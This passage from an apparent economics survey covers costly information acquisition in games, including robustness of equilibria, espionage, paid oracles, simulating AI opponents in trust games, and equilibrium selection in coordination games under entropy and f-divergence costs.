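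A small change in the payoffs moves both 0.5 and 0.6 only slightly, so the gap remains. But the differences in behaviour depended on exact ties, so they disappear in generic games. Denti and Ravid prove that in generic games, players who buy information can get, or come arbitrarily close to, any payoffs they could get with given information. When there are at least two states and at least two players with a real choice of action, buying information also makes further payoffs possible in a set of games with positive volume.

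### A planner who prepares for the worst

Denti and Ravid apply these bounds to a social planner who wants the sum of the players' payoffs to be high. The planner knows which base game each policy would create, but not what information the players could get or what it would cost. She judges each policy by the lowest total payoff it could produce under any information technology and in any equilibrium.

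If she assumes information is given, she looks for the BCE that minimises the sum of the players' gross values. This is a linear programme because gross values and the obedience constraints are linear in the outcome's probabilities. If she assumes players buy information, she minimises the sum of their uninformed values instead. Each uninformed value is the largest of several linear expressions, one for each fixed action, so the sum is convex and she can use convex programming. She can also make the problem linear by adding a variable for each player, requiring it to be at least the player's payoff from each fixed action, and minimising the sum of these variables.

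If the players are interchangeable, she can average any outcome over all orderings of the players without raising either total. She then needs to record only how many players take each action. With ten players, two actions and two states, describing an outcome takes 22 numbers instead of 2,048.

### Investors attacking a bank

Denti and Ravid study a game in which investors can attack a distressed institution, here a bank. It is a regime-change game, a type of model that economists use for currency crises, bank runs and revolts. Each of *n* investors can attack at a cost *k* between 0 and 1. The state is the number of attackers needed to bring the bank down. This threshold is always at least 2 and at most *n* − 2, so no investor can override all the others.

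| | Bank fails | Bank survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor attacks** | 1 − *k* | −*k* |
| **Investor stays out** | −*x* | 0 |

The positive number *x* is the harm that a failure does to an investor who stayed out.

For any investor, let *s* be the probability that the attack succeeds without her, and *r* the probability that it succeeds only if she joins. Never attacking gives her −*xs*, and always attacking gives her *s* + *r* − *k*. Averaging these payoffs with weights 1/(1 + *x*) and *x*/(1 + *x*) cancels the terms in *s* and leaves *x*(*r* − *k*)/(1 + *x*). The better of the two fixed actions gives her at least this average, and *r* can't be negative, so her uninformed value is at least −*xk*/(1 + *x*).

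She gets exactly that if her own choice never decides the result and the attack succeeds with probability *k*/(1 + *x*). One way to arrange this is a shared signal, unrelated to the bank's strength, that sends everyone to attack with that probability and otherwise keeps everyone out. As before, each investor strictly prefers to go along with the rest, so the outcome is obedient and separated. When information is bought, the worst-case total is therefore

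−*nxk*/(1 + *x*).

With *n* = 10, *k* = 0.5 and *x* = 1, everyone attacks a quarter of the time. Each investor has a gross value of 0.125 and an uninformed value of −0.25, so each would pay up to 0.375 to see the signal. If they all pay that much, their payoffs after paying total −2.5. The bank's threshold doesn't appear in the formula, so strengthening the bank, or making its strength more certain, doesn't improve this worst case as long as every possible threshold stays between 2 and *n* − 2.

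### When the bank's strength matters

If information is given, the total can fall to −2.5 only when each investor's uninformed value is −0.25 and her information is worth nothing to her. The first condition requires that no investor's choice ever decides the result and that the attack succeeds a quarter of the time. The second requires that an investor who receives the signal "attack" still believes the probability of success is only one quarter. Successful attacks must therefore involve few investors, and failed attacks must involve many.

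This is possible if the threshold is equally likely to be 2 or 8. When it is 2, three randomly chosen investors attack half the time and succeed, and otherwise nobody attacks. When it is 8, six randomly chosen investors attack three quarters of the time and fail, and otherwise nobody attacks. An investor told to attack is in a successful group with probability 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 and in a failed one with probability 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.225, so she puts the chance of success at one quarter. She is indifferent between attacking and staying out, and so is an investor told to stay out. The total is −2.5.

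This does not work if the threshold is equally likely to be 2 or 5, because the two values are too close together. No investor's choice can decide the result, so a successful attack needs at least one attacker to spare, and a failed one must be at least two short. A successful attack therefore involves at least three investors and a failed one at most three. An investor told to attack then puts the chance of success at one third at best. That makes attacking strictly better than staying out, so her information has some value, which she keeps when the information is given to her.

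Denti and Ravid give a general condition for two possible thresholds. Let *d* be the difference between them and *π* the probability of the higher one. The two worst cases are equal exactly when *d* ≥ 3 and

1 − *dπ*/3 ≤ *k*/(1 + *x*) ≤ *d*(1 − *π*)/3.

For thresholds of 2 and 8, the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 1, which is true. For 2 and 5, it becomes 0.5 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5, which is false. If the threshold is certain, *d* is zero and the condition always fails. Solving the linear programme gives the totals for given information.

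| Threshold | Worst-case total, information given | Worst-case total, information bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 8, equally likely | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| 2 or 5, equally likely | −2.38 | −2.50 |
| Certainly 5 | −1.77 | −2.50 |

Suppose a policy that costs 0.05 would change the possible thresholds from 2 and 8 to 2 and 5. A planner who thinks investors already have their information would adopt it, because it raises her worst case by about 0.12. A planner who thinks investors buy information would reject it, because she would pay 0.05 without improving her worst case. The first planner would adopt the policy even though it weakens the bank in the ordinary sense, making it easier to bring down half the time. She values it because it makes the threshold less uncertain.

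### Whether to judge policies by the worst case

The case for this standard is that a planner rarely knows what people can learn or what it costs them. Whatever the answers, players together get at least the worst-case total. This holds even if they settle on a bad equilibrium, which could still happen if the planner had an estimate of information costs.

But the guarantee can be too pessimistic to be very useful. In the bank example with bought information, all ten investors pay 0.375 to see a signal unrelated to the bank, and every vaguer version of the signal costs at least as much as it is worth. A planner may reasonably doubt that the market for financial news works this way.

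Judging policies by this standard can also lead to odd recommendations. If a tax raised the cost of attacking from 0.5 to 0.6, the worst-case total with bought information would fall from −2.5 to −3. When attacking costs more, an attack must succeed more often for an uninformed investor to be indifferent about joining it, and in the worst case it does. The calculation gives no weight to the possibility that the tax would discourage attacks.

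The welfare loss also depends on who receives the payments. Time and effort spent processing information are lost, but a fee paid to an analyst is income for the analyst. If a planner counts the analyst's profit as part of social welfare, subtracting the whole fee overstates the loss. Whether players buy more information than is good for them as a group depends instead on how one player's purchase affects the others.

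A planner who compared only the best possible totals would see no difference between bought and given information, so it matters that the comparison uses the worst case. For generic payoffs, the best totals are the same or arbitrarily close, because bought information can be almost free. A planner may also have goals other than maximizing the sum of payoffs. In his summary of the later version, Ravid reports that whenever the two sets of possible payoffs differ, the difference matters to some social planner.

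A planner who can bound what players spend on information can narrow the range. Suppose the market is still slightly worse than funding a project, and she knows that Ann and Bob each spend at most 0.1 on information. Each then keeps at least the larger of the uninformed value and the gross value minus 0.1. The worst case rises from 0.5 to 0.58, close to the 0.6 they are sure of when information is given. In this new worst case, they fund the worse project together 68% of the time and split up otherwise, so each earns 0.68 and spends 0.1.

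## Learning what other players know

Denti and Ravid's players can't investigate each other's signals, but they may want to, because those signals determine what the others will do.

Suppose Ann again gets 1 for picking the better of two projects, but Bob now gets 1 for picking whatever Ann picks. Ann follows a signal that is correct with probability 0.8. If Bob has a report on the projects with the same accuracy and independent errors, he matches Ann with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If he instead has a report that correctly identifies Ann's signal 80% of the time, he matches her with probability 0.8. Even if he knew for certain which project is better, he would match her with probability only 0.8, because he would not know when Ann is mistaken.

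Most earlier models rule out reports on Ann's signal by assuming independent acquisition, in which players can learn only about the state. Denti (2023) also considers unrestricted acquisition, in which players can choose any experiment on the state and the other players' signals.

### Experiments on other people's signals

In this model, an experiment for player *i* gives the probability *ξᵢ*(*xᵢ*|*θ*, *x₋ᵢ*) of each signal *xᵢ*, given the state *θ* and the list *x₋ᵢ* of signals that the other players receive. Ann may be learning about Bob's signal while he is learning about hers, so we can't construct the signals one at a time. Denti starts instead from a joint probability distribution *μ*(*θ*, *x*) of the state and everyone's signals, and works out which experiment it implies for each player:

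*ξᵢ*(*xᵢ*|*θ*, *x₋ᵢ*) = *μ*(*θ*, *x*) / *μ*(*θ*, *x₋ᵢ*).

An outcome is robust to information acquisition if some joint distribution of the state and the players' signals, together with a rule for acting on each signal, produces it, and no player would prefer a different experiment or rule. A player considering a switch takes the joint distribution of the state and the other players' signals as fixed.

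Every robust outcome is a BCE, but many BCEs are not robust. For example, in a BCE, a player whose payoff never varies can know everything and act on it, but if information is costly, the player would rather know nothing.

Denti and Ravid's model also allows signals to be correlated, but only through sources that exist whether or not anyone consults them. If Ann misreads a balance sheet, Bob can learn of her mistake in Denti's model, but in Denti and Ravid's he can learn of it only if it came from a source he can also consult, such as a misleading newspaper.

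### Garbling and shrinking

When players can learn about each other's signals, there are two ways to make an experiment noisier. Garbling adds noise to the experiment's result. Denti introduces a second operation, shrinking, which adds noise to the other players' signals and then runs the experiment on the altered signals.

Neither garbling nor shrinking is a special case of the other. An experiment that always reports "A" and one that reports the result of a coin toss are both useless, so each is a garbling of the other. But neither is a shrinking of the other, because altering Ann's signal does not change how often a useless experiment reports "A".

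Conversely, an experiment can be a shrinking of another without being a garbling of it. Suppose Ann's signal is "strongly A", "weakly A" or "B". One experiment tells Bob whether it is "weakly A", and another tells him whether it is "B". Swapping the labels "weakly A" and "B" before running one experiment produces the other, so each is a shrinking of the other. Neither is a garbling of the other, because knowing whether Ann's signal is "weakly A" isn't enough to determine whether it is "B".

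Denti's main results assume that if an experiment is available, its garblings and shrinkings are also available and cost no more. Mutual information meets this assumption, but costs that make some signals harder to tell apart than others generally don't. Under such costs, identifying "weakly A", which lies between the other two signals, may cost more than identifying "B".

### Why recommendations must include coin tosses

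If players are given their information, or can learn only about the state, an analyst can replace each signal with the action it leads to. This doesn't work when players can investigate each other's signals. In matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, each player shows heads half the time. If Ann used a signal to decide which face to show, Bob could pay to learn about that signal. If she tosses a coin in private, her signal contains nothing for him to learn. The outcome is the same in both cases, but Bob has a reason to buy information only in the first.

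Denti's revelation principle therefore uses recommendations of mixed actions, such as "show heads with probability one half", and leaves each player to randomize. The argument also needs the assumption about shrinking. Suppose Ann picks A whether her signal is "strongly A" or "weakly A", and Bob's experiment responds differently to the two signals. Replacing both with the recommendation "pick A" removes the distinction his experiment relied on. We can give him a new experiment that takes "pick A", randomly selects one of the two original signals in the right proportions, and runs his old experiment on it. This preserves everyone's behaviour. It is also a shrinking, so it costs Bob no more than before.

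### When players can learn realised actions

Denti shows that if there is no uncertain state, every Nash equilibrium is robust as long as garblings cost no more than the original experiments. This includes mixed equilibria, because players randomize with private coin tosses. Their signals are useless, their actions are independent, and nobody gains by investigating anyone else.

But players ultimately care about what others do, and sometimes they can learn that too. Denti calls an outcome strongly robust if it passes the same test when each player's signal determines their action. A player can still randomize, but only through the signal, which other players can pay to learn about.

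Spying at a low enough price eliminates the equilibrium of matching pennies. A player who knows nothing wins half the time, and a player who knows which side of the coin the opponent chose always wins. Full information is therefore worth 0.5. At any lower price, a player would buy it, and the opponent would have reason to abandon the original plan. If partial information is also for sale at a mutual information cost, the equilibrium fails however high the unit cost is. At a unit cost of 1, for example, a player facing even odds would buy enough information to win 73% of the time. Since matching pennies has no other correlated equilibrium, no outcome is strongly robust.

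The appropriate standard depends on when players randomize. A goalkeeper may be able to find out where a striker has decided to aim, but not if the striker decides at the last moment.

Strongly robust outcomes exist in potential games, where a single function measures every player's gain from changing actions. Denti proves this for mutual information costs and shows that behaviour in these games follows a joint version of the logit rule.

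### A game with no robust outcome

Robust outcomes can also fail to exist when coin tosses are private. In Denti's example, the first player wants to match the state and the second wants to match the first, just as Ann wants the better project and Bob wants to match Ann. Each player can choose any experiment on the state and the other player's signal, at a mutual information cost.

Ann cares only about the projects, so she won't pay for a signal that also reflects Bob's signal. Her choice must therefore be independent of his, given the state. Bob cares only about Ann's choice, so his choice must be independent of the state, given hers. Once we know both the state and Ann's choice, the probability that Bob picks A can depend only on the state by the first condition, and only on Ann's choice by the second. Every combination of the two occurs, so the probability can depend on neither, and Bob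 must be choosing without learning about either. But if information is cheap, he would pay to learn about Ann's choice.

To see the problem, suppose the unit cost is 0.5. If Ann learns only about the projects, she buys a signal that is 88% accurate, and Bob buys a report on her signal that is also 88% accurate. In the resulting joint distribution, Ann is right 98% of the time when Bob has picked the better project and 50% of the time when he hasn't, so her signal contains information about his as well as about the projects. Under Denti's definition she pays for both, at a total cost of 0.238. An experiment on the projects alone would be just as accurate and cost 0.164, so she switches. Bob's existing signal then matches hers only 72% of the time, and he wants to investigate her again.

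The result depends on the assumption that Ann and Bob learn at the same time. If Ann finished her research before Bob looked at her signal, she would pay only for what she learned about the projects, and both could stay with an accuracy of 0.88. The result also depends on the players' interests being asymmetric. If Ann got an extra 1 for matching Bob, the game would be a potential game and a robust outcome would exist. Denti leaves largely open the question of when robust outcomes exist in general.

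This is consistent with Denti and Ravid's result that every base game has a separated BCE. That result requires only one suitable technology for each game, such as free, useless experiments, whereas Denti's example fixes a particular cost function and lets the players learn about each other's signals. The outcome in which Ann is right 88% of the time and Bob matches her 88% of the time is in fact a separated BCE. Some prices would support it if the recommendations were drawn at random in advance, because Ann's costs would then not change when Bob learned about her recommendation.

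### Espionage

In other models, a player can pay to learn an opponent's move directly. This information is worthless if the move is predictable, so a player has reason to spy only if the opponent randomizes between actions. An opponent who randomizes must be indifferent between those actions, which limits how much the spy can know.

In *Games with espionage*, Solan and Yariv (2004) let one player buy noisy information about what the other has already decided to do. One of their applications is the chain-store game, in which an entrant decides whether to enter a market and the incumbent has a policy of either fighting or accommodating entrants. Suppose the incumbent gets 2 if nobody enters, 1 if it accommodates an entrant and 0 if it fights one. The entrant gains from entering if the incumbent accommodates and loses if the incumbent fights.

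Without spying, the incumbent does better to accommodate once the entrant has entered, so the entrant enters and the incumbent gets 1. An incumbent that could publicly commit to fighting would keep the entrant out and get 2. Solan and Yariv find that espionage occurs in chain-store games if and only if these two payoffs differ. An earlier version, *Games with Espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 1998), finds that some incumbents fight and others accommodate if spying is cheap enough.

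Suppose the entrant buys a report on the incumbent's policy that is right with probability *q*, and enters unless the report is "fight". An incumbent that accommodates expects *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 2 = 2 − *q*, while one that fights expects 2*q*. These payoffs are equal only at *q* = 2/3. Every incumbent would fight if the report were more accurate and accommodate if it were less accurate, so in either case the entrant would have nothing to learn.

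The price of the report doesn't appear in this calculation, because the incumbent doesn't pay it. This helps explain why Solan and Yariv find that, in games with two players and two actions each, apart from degenerate cases, the price determines whether the spy buys information but not which information. They also find that the spy acts as though the report were certainly true, even though it is sometimes wrong. The spy's action therefore varies with the opponent's, and the 1998 version shows that the resulting outcomes are all correlated equilibria.

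### Oracles that answer or stay silent

Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, study games in which one player pays an amount *x* to an "oracle", which reveals the opponent's actual move with probability *I*(*x*) and otherwise reveals nothing. The opponent knows that the move may be revealed but not whether it has been.

In the first example, a buyer and an opponent each choose "low" or "high". The opponent pays the buyer 1 if both choose low, 2 if both choose high, and nothing otherwise. Without an oracle, each player chooses low two thirds of the time and the buyer expects to win 2/3. Knowing the opponent's move would raise this to 4/3, so the buyer keeps paying the oracle more as long as an extra 0.01 raises the chance of an answer by more than 0.015.

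Young and Belmonte solve the game for any oracle. The table applies their solution to *I*(*x*) = √(*kx*), where a higher *k* means cheaper information.

| *k* | Chance of an answer | Amount paid | Buyer chooses low if there is no answer | Opponent chooses low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | 0 | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.083 | 78% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.167 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.083 | 100% | 83% |
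| 6 | 50% | 0.042 | 100% | 92% |

As information gets cheaper, the buyer at first buys more of it. An answer reduces the opponent's payoff by 2 if the opponent chose high and by only 1 if the opponent chose low, so the oracle makes high riskier. The buyer compensates by choosing low more often when no answer comes, which keeps the opponent willing to choose high. Once the chance of an answer reaches one half, the buyer chooses low every time no answer comes and can't compensate any further. If information gets even cheaper, the buyer buys the same amount, and the opponent chooses low more often.

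In a larger example with prizes of 1, 2 and 4, this pattern occurs twice. The buyer's chance of an answer stays at one fifth until the opponent has given up the riskiest action, then rises to one half and levels off again. Young and Belmonte prove that games with mixed equilibria commonly alternate this way, while pure equilibria are unaffected.

### Simulating an AI opponent

A player who has an AI agent's source code may be able to run it and see what the agent will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay a fixed cost to learn the other's exact move this way, and then plays a best response to it.

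In the main example, Alice decides whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her savings and the company gains $150,000. If she walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, she walks away in every equilibrium, because the company would defect if she trusted it.

Suppose Alice can simulate the AI for $7,000. She can't do so every time in equilibrium, because the AI would then always cooperate and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. In the new equilibrium, the AI defects 7% of the time. Simulation saves Alice $100,000 in those cases, so it is worth 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 on average, which is what it costs. She simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. If the AI defects, the company gets $150,000 the one time in six that Alice doesn't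 simulate, or $25,000 on average, the same as from cooperating. Alice expects $16,250 and the company $25,000, so both do better than if she walks away.

If the fee fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because that rate depends only on the company's payoffs, but the AI would defect only 1% of the time. A lower fee therefore makes the AI more trustworthy without making Alice check it more often. However, the equilibrium in which the company defects and Alice walks away exists at any fee, because she gains nothing by simulating an AI that she already expects to defect.

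Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, meaning that both players do better when the simulated player can publicly commit to an action than in any equilibrium of the original game. If the simulation cost is low enough, and ties between the simulator's best responses don't affect the other player, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium of the original game.

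In other games, simulation can do harm. In zero-sum games, it can help only the simulator. It can even hurt the simulator, as in this game, where the row player can simulate the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is always better for the column player, so without simulation the row player chooses Down and gets 2. If the column player expects the row player to simulate, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and respond with Up. The row player then gets only 1. Free simulation adds this equilibrium to the original one, and a subsidy for simulating leaves only the new one.

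If cooperation depends on a secret, both players are worse off when one can learn the other's secret. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two people can start a profitable business, and one of them then protects the money with a random password. If the other can cheaply learn the password by simulating that choice, they will steal the money, so the business never starts.

### Predicting the odds but not the move

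The password example assumes that simulation reveals even the result of a random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent whose source of randomness nobody can predict, so simulating the agent reveals only the probabilities of its moves. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, simulating it does not help an opponent beat it. This difference resembles the one between robustness and strong robustness, although here the simulator learns the opponent's chosen strategy, even if it is unexpected.

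This weaker kind of simulation doesn't help in the simple trust game. In the 2024 version, Alice and Bob, the robot's owner, each gain 20 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. If Alice simulates a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, she will still trust it, so Bob has no reason to make it cooperate every time. He can lower the rate to 100/120, or about 83%, before she would do better to walk away. But at that rate she gains nothing from trusting the robot and can't recover the cost of simulating it. She therefore won't simulate, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the robot sees the simulator's move before acting.

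Both players can benefit if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can secretly choose partial trust. If the robot cooperates, each side gains 10, and if it defects, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. She prefers partial trust when the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, and partial trust is worse for Bob. He therefore has a reason to keep the rate at 88%, where full trust still gives Alice an expected gain of about 5.9. If simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both profit.

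Hiding the robot's random choices can also help when cooperation requires privacy. For example, someone who learns only that a password is random can't use that fact to steal the money it protects.

All these results assume that the agent can't tell a simulation from the real interaction and that its owner deploys the same code the other player examined. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might supply fake code or change the code later, and that more capable AI agents may be harder to fool with a simulation.

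## Coordination games when information becomes cheap

When two players know the payoffs exactly, a coordination game can have several equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one they will play. Economists have tried to narrow the possibilities by assuming that information about the payoffs has a small cost, then asking which equilibria remain as that cost goes to zero.

Suppose Ann and Bob can each invest in a project or stay out. Investing pays *t* if both invest and *t* − *r* if only one does, and staying out pays 0. The state is *t*, and *r* is a known positive number. With *r* = 1, investing is better whatever the other does if *t* is above 1, and staying out is better if *t* is below 0. If *t* is between 0 and 1, there are three equilibria: both invest, both stay out, or each invests with probability 1 − *t*. Ann and Bob both do best in the first.

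### Why noisy signals select one equilibrium

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten argued that players should coordinate on the risk-dominant action, the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Investing against such an opponent gives an average payoff of *t* − *r*/2, so investing is risk dominant when *t* exceeds *r*/2.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason for this choice in 1993 using what they called global games, in which each player sees the state with a small error of their own. Suppose *r* = 1 and, before the signals arrive, all values of *t* in a wide range are equally likely. Ann invests if her signal is above 1. If it is just below 1, there is nearly an even chance that Bob's is above 1 and that he invests, so her expected payoff from investing is close to 1 − 0.5 or more. She therefore invests at that signal too, and so does Bob.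 The same argument applies to successively lower signals down to 0.5, where the expected payoff from investing is zero if the other player is equally likely to invest or stay out. A matching argument starts from signals below 0, where staying out is better, and works up to 0.5. In the only remaining equilibrium, each player invests when their signal is above 0.5.

The argument can still hold when investors pay for their signals. Szkup and Trevino, in *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*, study a project that succeeds only if enough people invest. Each investor buys a signal with normally distributed noise and chooses its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the noise. If *τ* is the precision of the prior, the investment stage has a single equilibrium as long as every signal has a precision above *τ*²/(2π). The whole game also has a single equilibrium under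 further conditions. But these investors can choose only the amount of noise. They cannot, for example, buy a report on whether *t* is above 0.3.

### Entropy costs leave many equilibria

Ming Yang removed that restriction in *Coordination with flexible information acquisition* (2015). His players can buy any experiment on the state at a mutual information cost, but can't learn about each other's signals. Denti reports that Yang found that when information is cheap, players may coordinate on any equilibrium of the game with known payoffs.

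To see why, suppose Bob invests exactly when *t* is above 0.3, again with *r* = 1. Investing then pays Ann about 0.3 when *t* is just above 0.3 and about −0.7 when it is just below, so she wants to know which side the state is on. With a mutual-information cost, telling 0.299 from 0.301 is no harder than telling 0 from 1, so she can learn this almost perfectly at little cost. Bob then has the same reason to invest only when *t* is above 0.3. The same argument works for any other threshold between 0 and 1.

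For example, suppose *t* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2, and information costs 0.05 per nat. We can find equilibria by applying the logit rule to each investor's payoff, given how the other behaves. In one, each investor's probability of investing jumps from almost zero to 99.8% at *t* = 0.3. In another, it jumps from 1.7% to almost 100% at *t* = 0.8. To coordinate their actions, the investors now have to coordinate what they learn.

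### Telling nearby states apart

Morris and Yang (2022), in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, keep the assumption that players learn only about the state but change the cost of learning. They describe each player's behaviour by a rule that gives the probability of investing at each value of *t*. If that probability jumps at some value, the player must be able to distinguish states that are arbitrarily close together. When such a jump is infinitely costly, and shifting a rule slightly along the *t* scale changes its cost only slightly, only one equilibrium remains as information becomes cheap. In the investment game, players then invest when *t* is above *r*/2.

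Suppose *r* = 1 and each investor's probability of investing rises steadily from 0 to 1 as *t* goes from 0.29 to 0.31. If Ann shifted her whole rule up slightly, she would give up some investments in this range, where Bob invests half the time on average. Those investments paid her 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on average, so she would gain by giving them up. Her information costs would hardly change, because she would draw an equally sharp distinction in almost the same place. If the range were centred on 0.7, the marginal investments would pay 0.2 on average, and she would shift her rule down. She has no reason to shift it only if the range is centred on 0.5.

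This argument fails if Bob's probability of investing jumps from 0 to 1 at exactly 0.3. Ann then never faces a state in which Bob is about as likely to invest as not, so she has no reason to shift her threshold.

Morris and Yang illustrate the condition with a cost function that compares the player's behavior across states. For each pair of states *t* and *t*′, it measures how differently the player behaves in the two and weights that difference by |*t* − *t*′|^(−*α*). The cost is the sum over all pairs. A higher *α* makes nearby states relatively harder to tell apart. Jumps are infinitely costly exactly when *α* is at least 2, and Pomatto and colleagues propose a value of 2 for numerical states. When *α* is close to 0, distance hardly matters and many equilibria remain, as they do under mutual information.

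Investors can also end up at *r*/2 when a jump has a finite cost, as long as they always prefer a smooth approximation to it. Suppose *α* = 1.5 and the cost depends on the absolute difference between the two probabilities of investing. If a player replaces a jump with a steady rise over a range of width *w*, the loss in payoff is proportional to *w*, while the saving in information cost is proportional to the square root of *w*. As *w* shrinks, the loss falls faster than the saving, so the replacement is worthwhile if the range is narrow enough, however cheap information is.

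This also gives a different explanation for the result in global games. A signal with added noise can't separate states that are arbitrarily close, so it meets Morris and Yang's condition. Players can have far more choice over their signals than in a global game and still use the same threshold.

### A potential for the investment game

Denti keeps the mutual information cost but makes acquisition unrestricted, so players can also learn about each other's signals. His main result is for potential games, which have a function *v*, the potential, such that

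*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*) − *uᵢ*(*bᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*) = *v*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*) − *v*(*bᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*, *θ*).

We construct the potential for the investment game by starting at 0 when both stay out. If Ann alone invests, her payoff changes by *t* − *r*, so the potential becomes *t* − *r*. If Bob then joins her, his payoff changes from 0 to *t*, so the potential becomes 2*t* − *r*.

| Potential | Bob invests | Bob stays out |
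|---|---|---|
| **Ann invests** | 2*t* − *r* | *t* − *r* |
| **Ann stays out** | *t* − *r* | 0 |

When *t* is between 0 and *r*, the potential is highest where both players invest if 2*t* − *r* is positive, or equivalently if *t* exceeds *r*/2. Otherwise it is highest where both stay out. It is never highest where only one invests. The potential measures incentives to switch, not how well off the players are. At *t* = 0.4 and *r* = 1, both would gain 0.4 by investing together, but the potential is higher when both stay out.

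### The joint logit rule

Denti first considers what one player does given the state and the other players' actions. If each signal determines an action, Matějka and McKay's rule makes player *i*'s probability of choosing *aᵢ* proportional to *Pᵢ*(*aᵢ*)e^(*uᵢ*/*κ*), where *Pᵢ*(*aᵢ*) is the average probability of that action and *κ* is the unit cost. Only payoff differences between a player's own actions matter, so we can replace *uᵢ* with *v*. The players' separate rules then fit together into a single rule for the whole list of actions *a*:

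*P*(*a*|*θ*) = Π*ᵢ* *Pᵢ*(*aᵢ*) e^(*v*(*a*,*θ*)/*κ*) / Σ*_b* Π*ᵢ* *Pᵢ*(*bᵢ*) e^(*v*(*b*,*θ*)/*κ*).

This is the joint logit rule. The averages *Pᵢ* come from an auxiliary game in which each player independently chooses a probability for each of their actions, and all players receive the same payoff,

*V*(*P*₁, …, *Pₙ*) = Σ*_θ* *π*(*θ*) ln(Σ*ₐ* Π*ᵢ* *Pᵢ*(*aᵢ*) e^(*v*(*a*,*θ*)/*κ*)).

Any Nash equilibrium of the auxiliary game gives averages that work in the joint rule, and every strongly robust outcome comes from such an equilibrium. Players choose independently in the auxiliary game, but their choices determine how strongly their actions are correlated in the original game. With one player, the result reduces to Matějka and McKay's. If players can also randomize privately, the same formulas hold with mixed actions in place of actions.

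The rule depends on the potential. As a partial converse, Denti shows that a game with a strongly robust outcome under these costs must have a potential, at least over the actions and states that occur in that outcome.

In the investment game, suppose *r* = 1 and *t* is equally likely to be −0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 1.2. These states are symmetric around 0.5, so the auxiliary game has an equilibrium in which both averages are one half. The averages cancel from the joint rule, and the probabilities at each *t* are proportional to e^((2*t* − 1)/*κ*) if both players invest, e^((*t* − 1)/*κ*) for each of the two outcomes in which only one invests, and 1 if neither does. At *t* = 0.6, this gives the following results.

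| Unit cost *κ* | Both invest | Only one invests | Neither invests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68.1% | 6.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.1 | 87.7% | 0.4% | 11.9% |
| 0.05 | 98.2% | less than 0.01% | 1.8% |

At *t* = 0.4, the figures for "both" and "neither" swap places.

At *t* = 0.6, an investor gives up 0.6 by staying out when the other invests and loses 0.4 by investing alone, so investors spend more to avoid the first mistake. At *κ* = 0.05, the odds against staying out when the other invests are e¹² to 1, and the odds against investing when the other stays out are e⁸ to 1. Both figures describe the same joint distribution, so both investing is e¹²/e⁸ = e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as neither investing.

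Denti proves that as the cost of information vanishes, the probability of the actions that maximise the potential goes to 1 in each state where the potential has a single maximum. This holds for every robust outcome, including those with private coin tosses. The result requires each of those actions to be the player's only equilibrium action in some state. In the investment game, this means there must be some chance, however small, that *t* is above *r* and some chance that it is below 0. In the limit, Ann and Bob then both invest when *t* exceeds *r*/2 and both stay out when it is lower.

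The equilibrium with a threshold of 0.3 doesn't survive when Ann can learn about Bob's signal. At *t* = 0.4, she would invest and lose 0.6 on the rare occasions when Bob mistakenly stayed out, so she will pay to detect some of those mistakes.

Morris and Yang point out that this reasoning needs a limited number of players and a very high information cost for perfect coordination. With a continuum of players, individual mistakes average out, so total investment could reveal the state perfectly and many equilibria would return. They would also return if changing behaviour in a small set of states never changed the cost by more than a proportionate amount, because players could then all use the same sharp threshold without excessive cost.

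### Selection under f-divergence costs

Denti extends the analysis to symmetric games with two players and two actions, and to costs based on other f-divergences. These costs apply a convex function *f* to the probability of a player's signal given the state and the other player's signal, divided by the signal's average probability. Mutual information is the case *f*(*x*) = *x* ln *x*. Denti assumes that *f* becomes infinitely steep as *x* approaches zero, which makes it infinitely costly at the margin to eliminate the last chance of a mistake. Without this assumption, players would acquire full information once its cost was low enough, and the original multiplicity of equilibria would return.

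His result is weaker here than for mutual information. In the limit, players always coordinate, and in any state where investing is risk dominant, the probability that both invest is at least its average across all states. In the investment game, this probability also never falls as *t* rises, but it need not be 1 when investing is risk dominant.

For example, we can take *f*(*x*) = (1 − √*x*)² and keep the same four states. When information is cheap, the chance of staying out when the other invests is about *κ*²/(2*t*²), and the chance of investing when the other stays out is about *κ*²/(2(1 − *t*)²). Both go to zero, but their ratio stays fixed, so both investing is (*t*/(1 − *t*))² times as likely as neither investing. At *t* = 0.6, both invest 69% of the time in the limit and both stay out 31% of the time. At *t* = 0.4, these percentages are reversed. Under mutual information, the ratio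 of the two mistake probabilities goes to zero or infinity, so one equilibrium has probability one in the limit.

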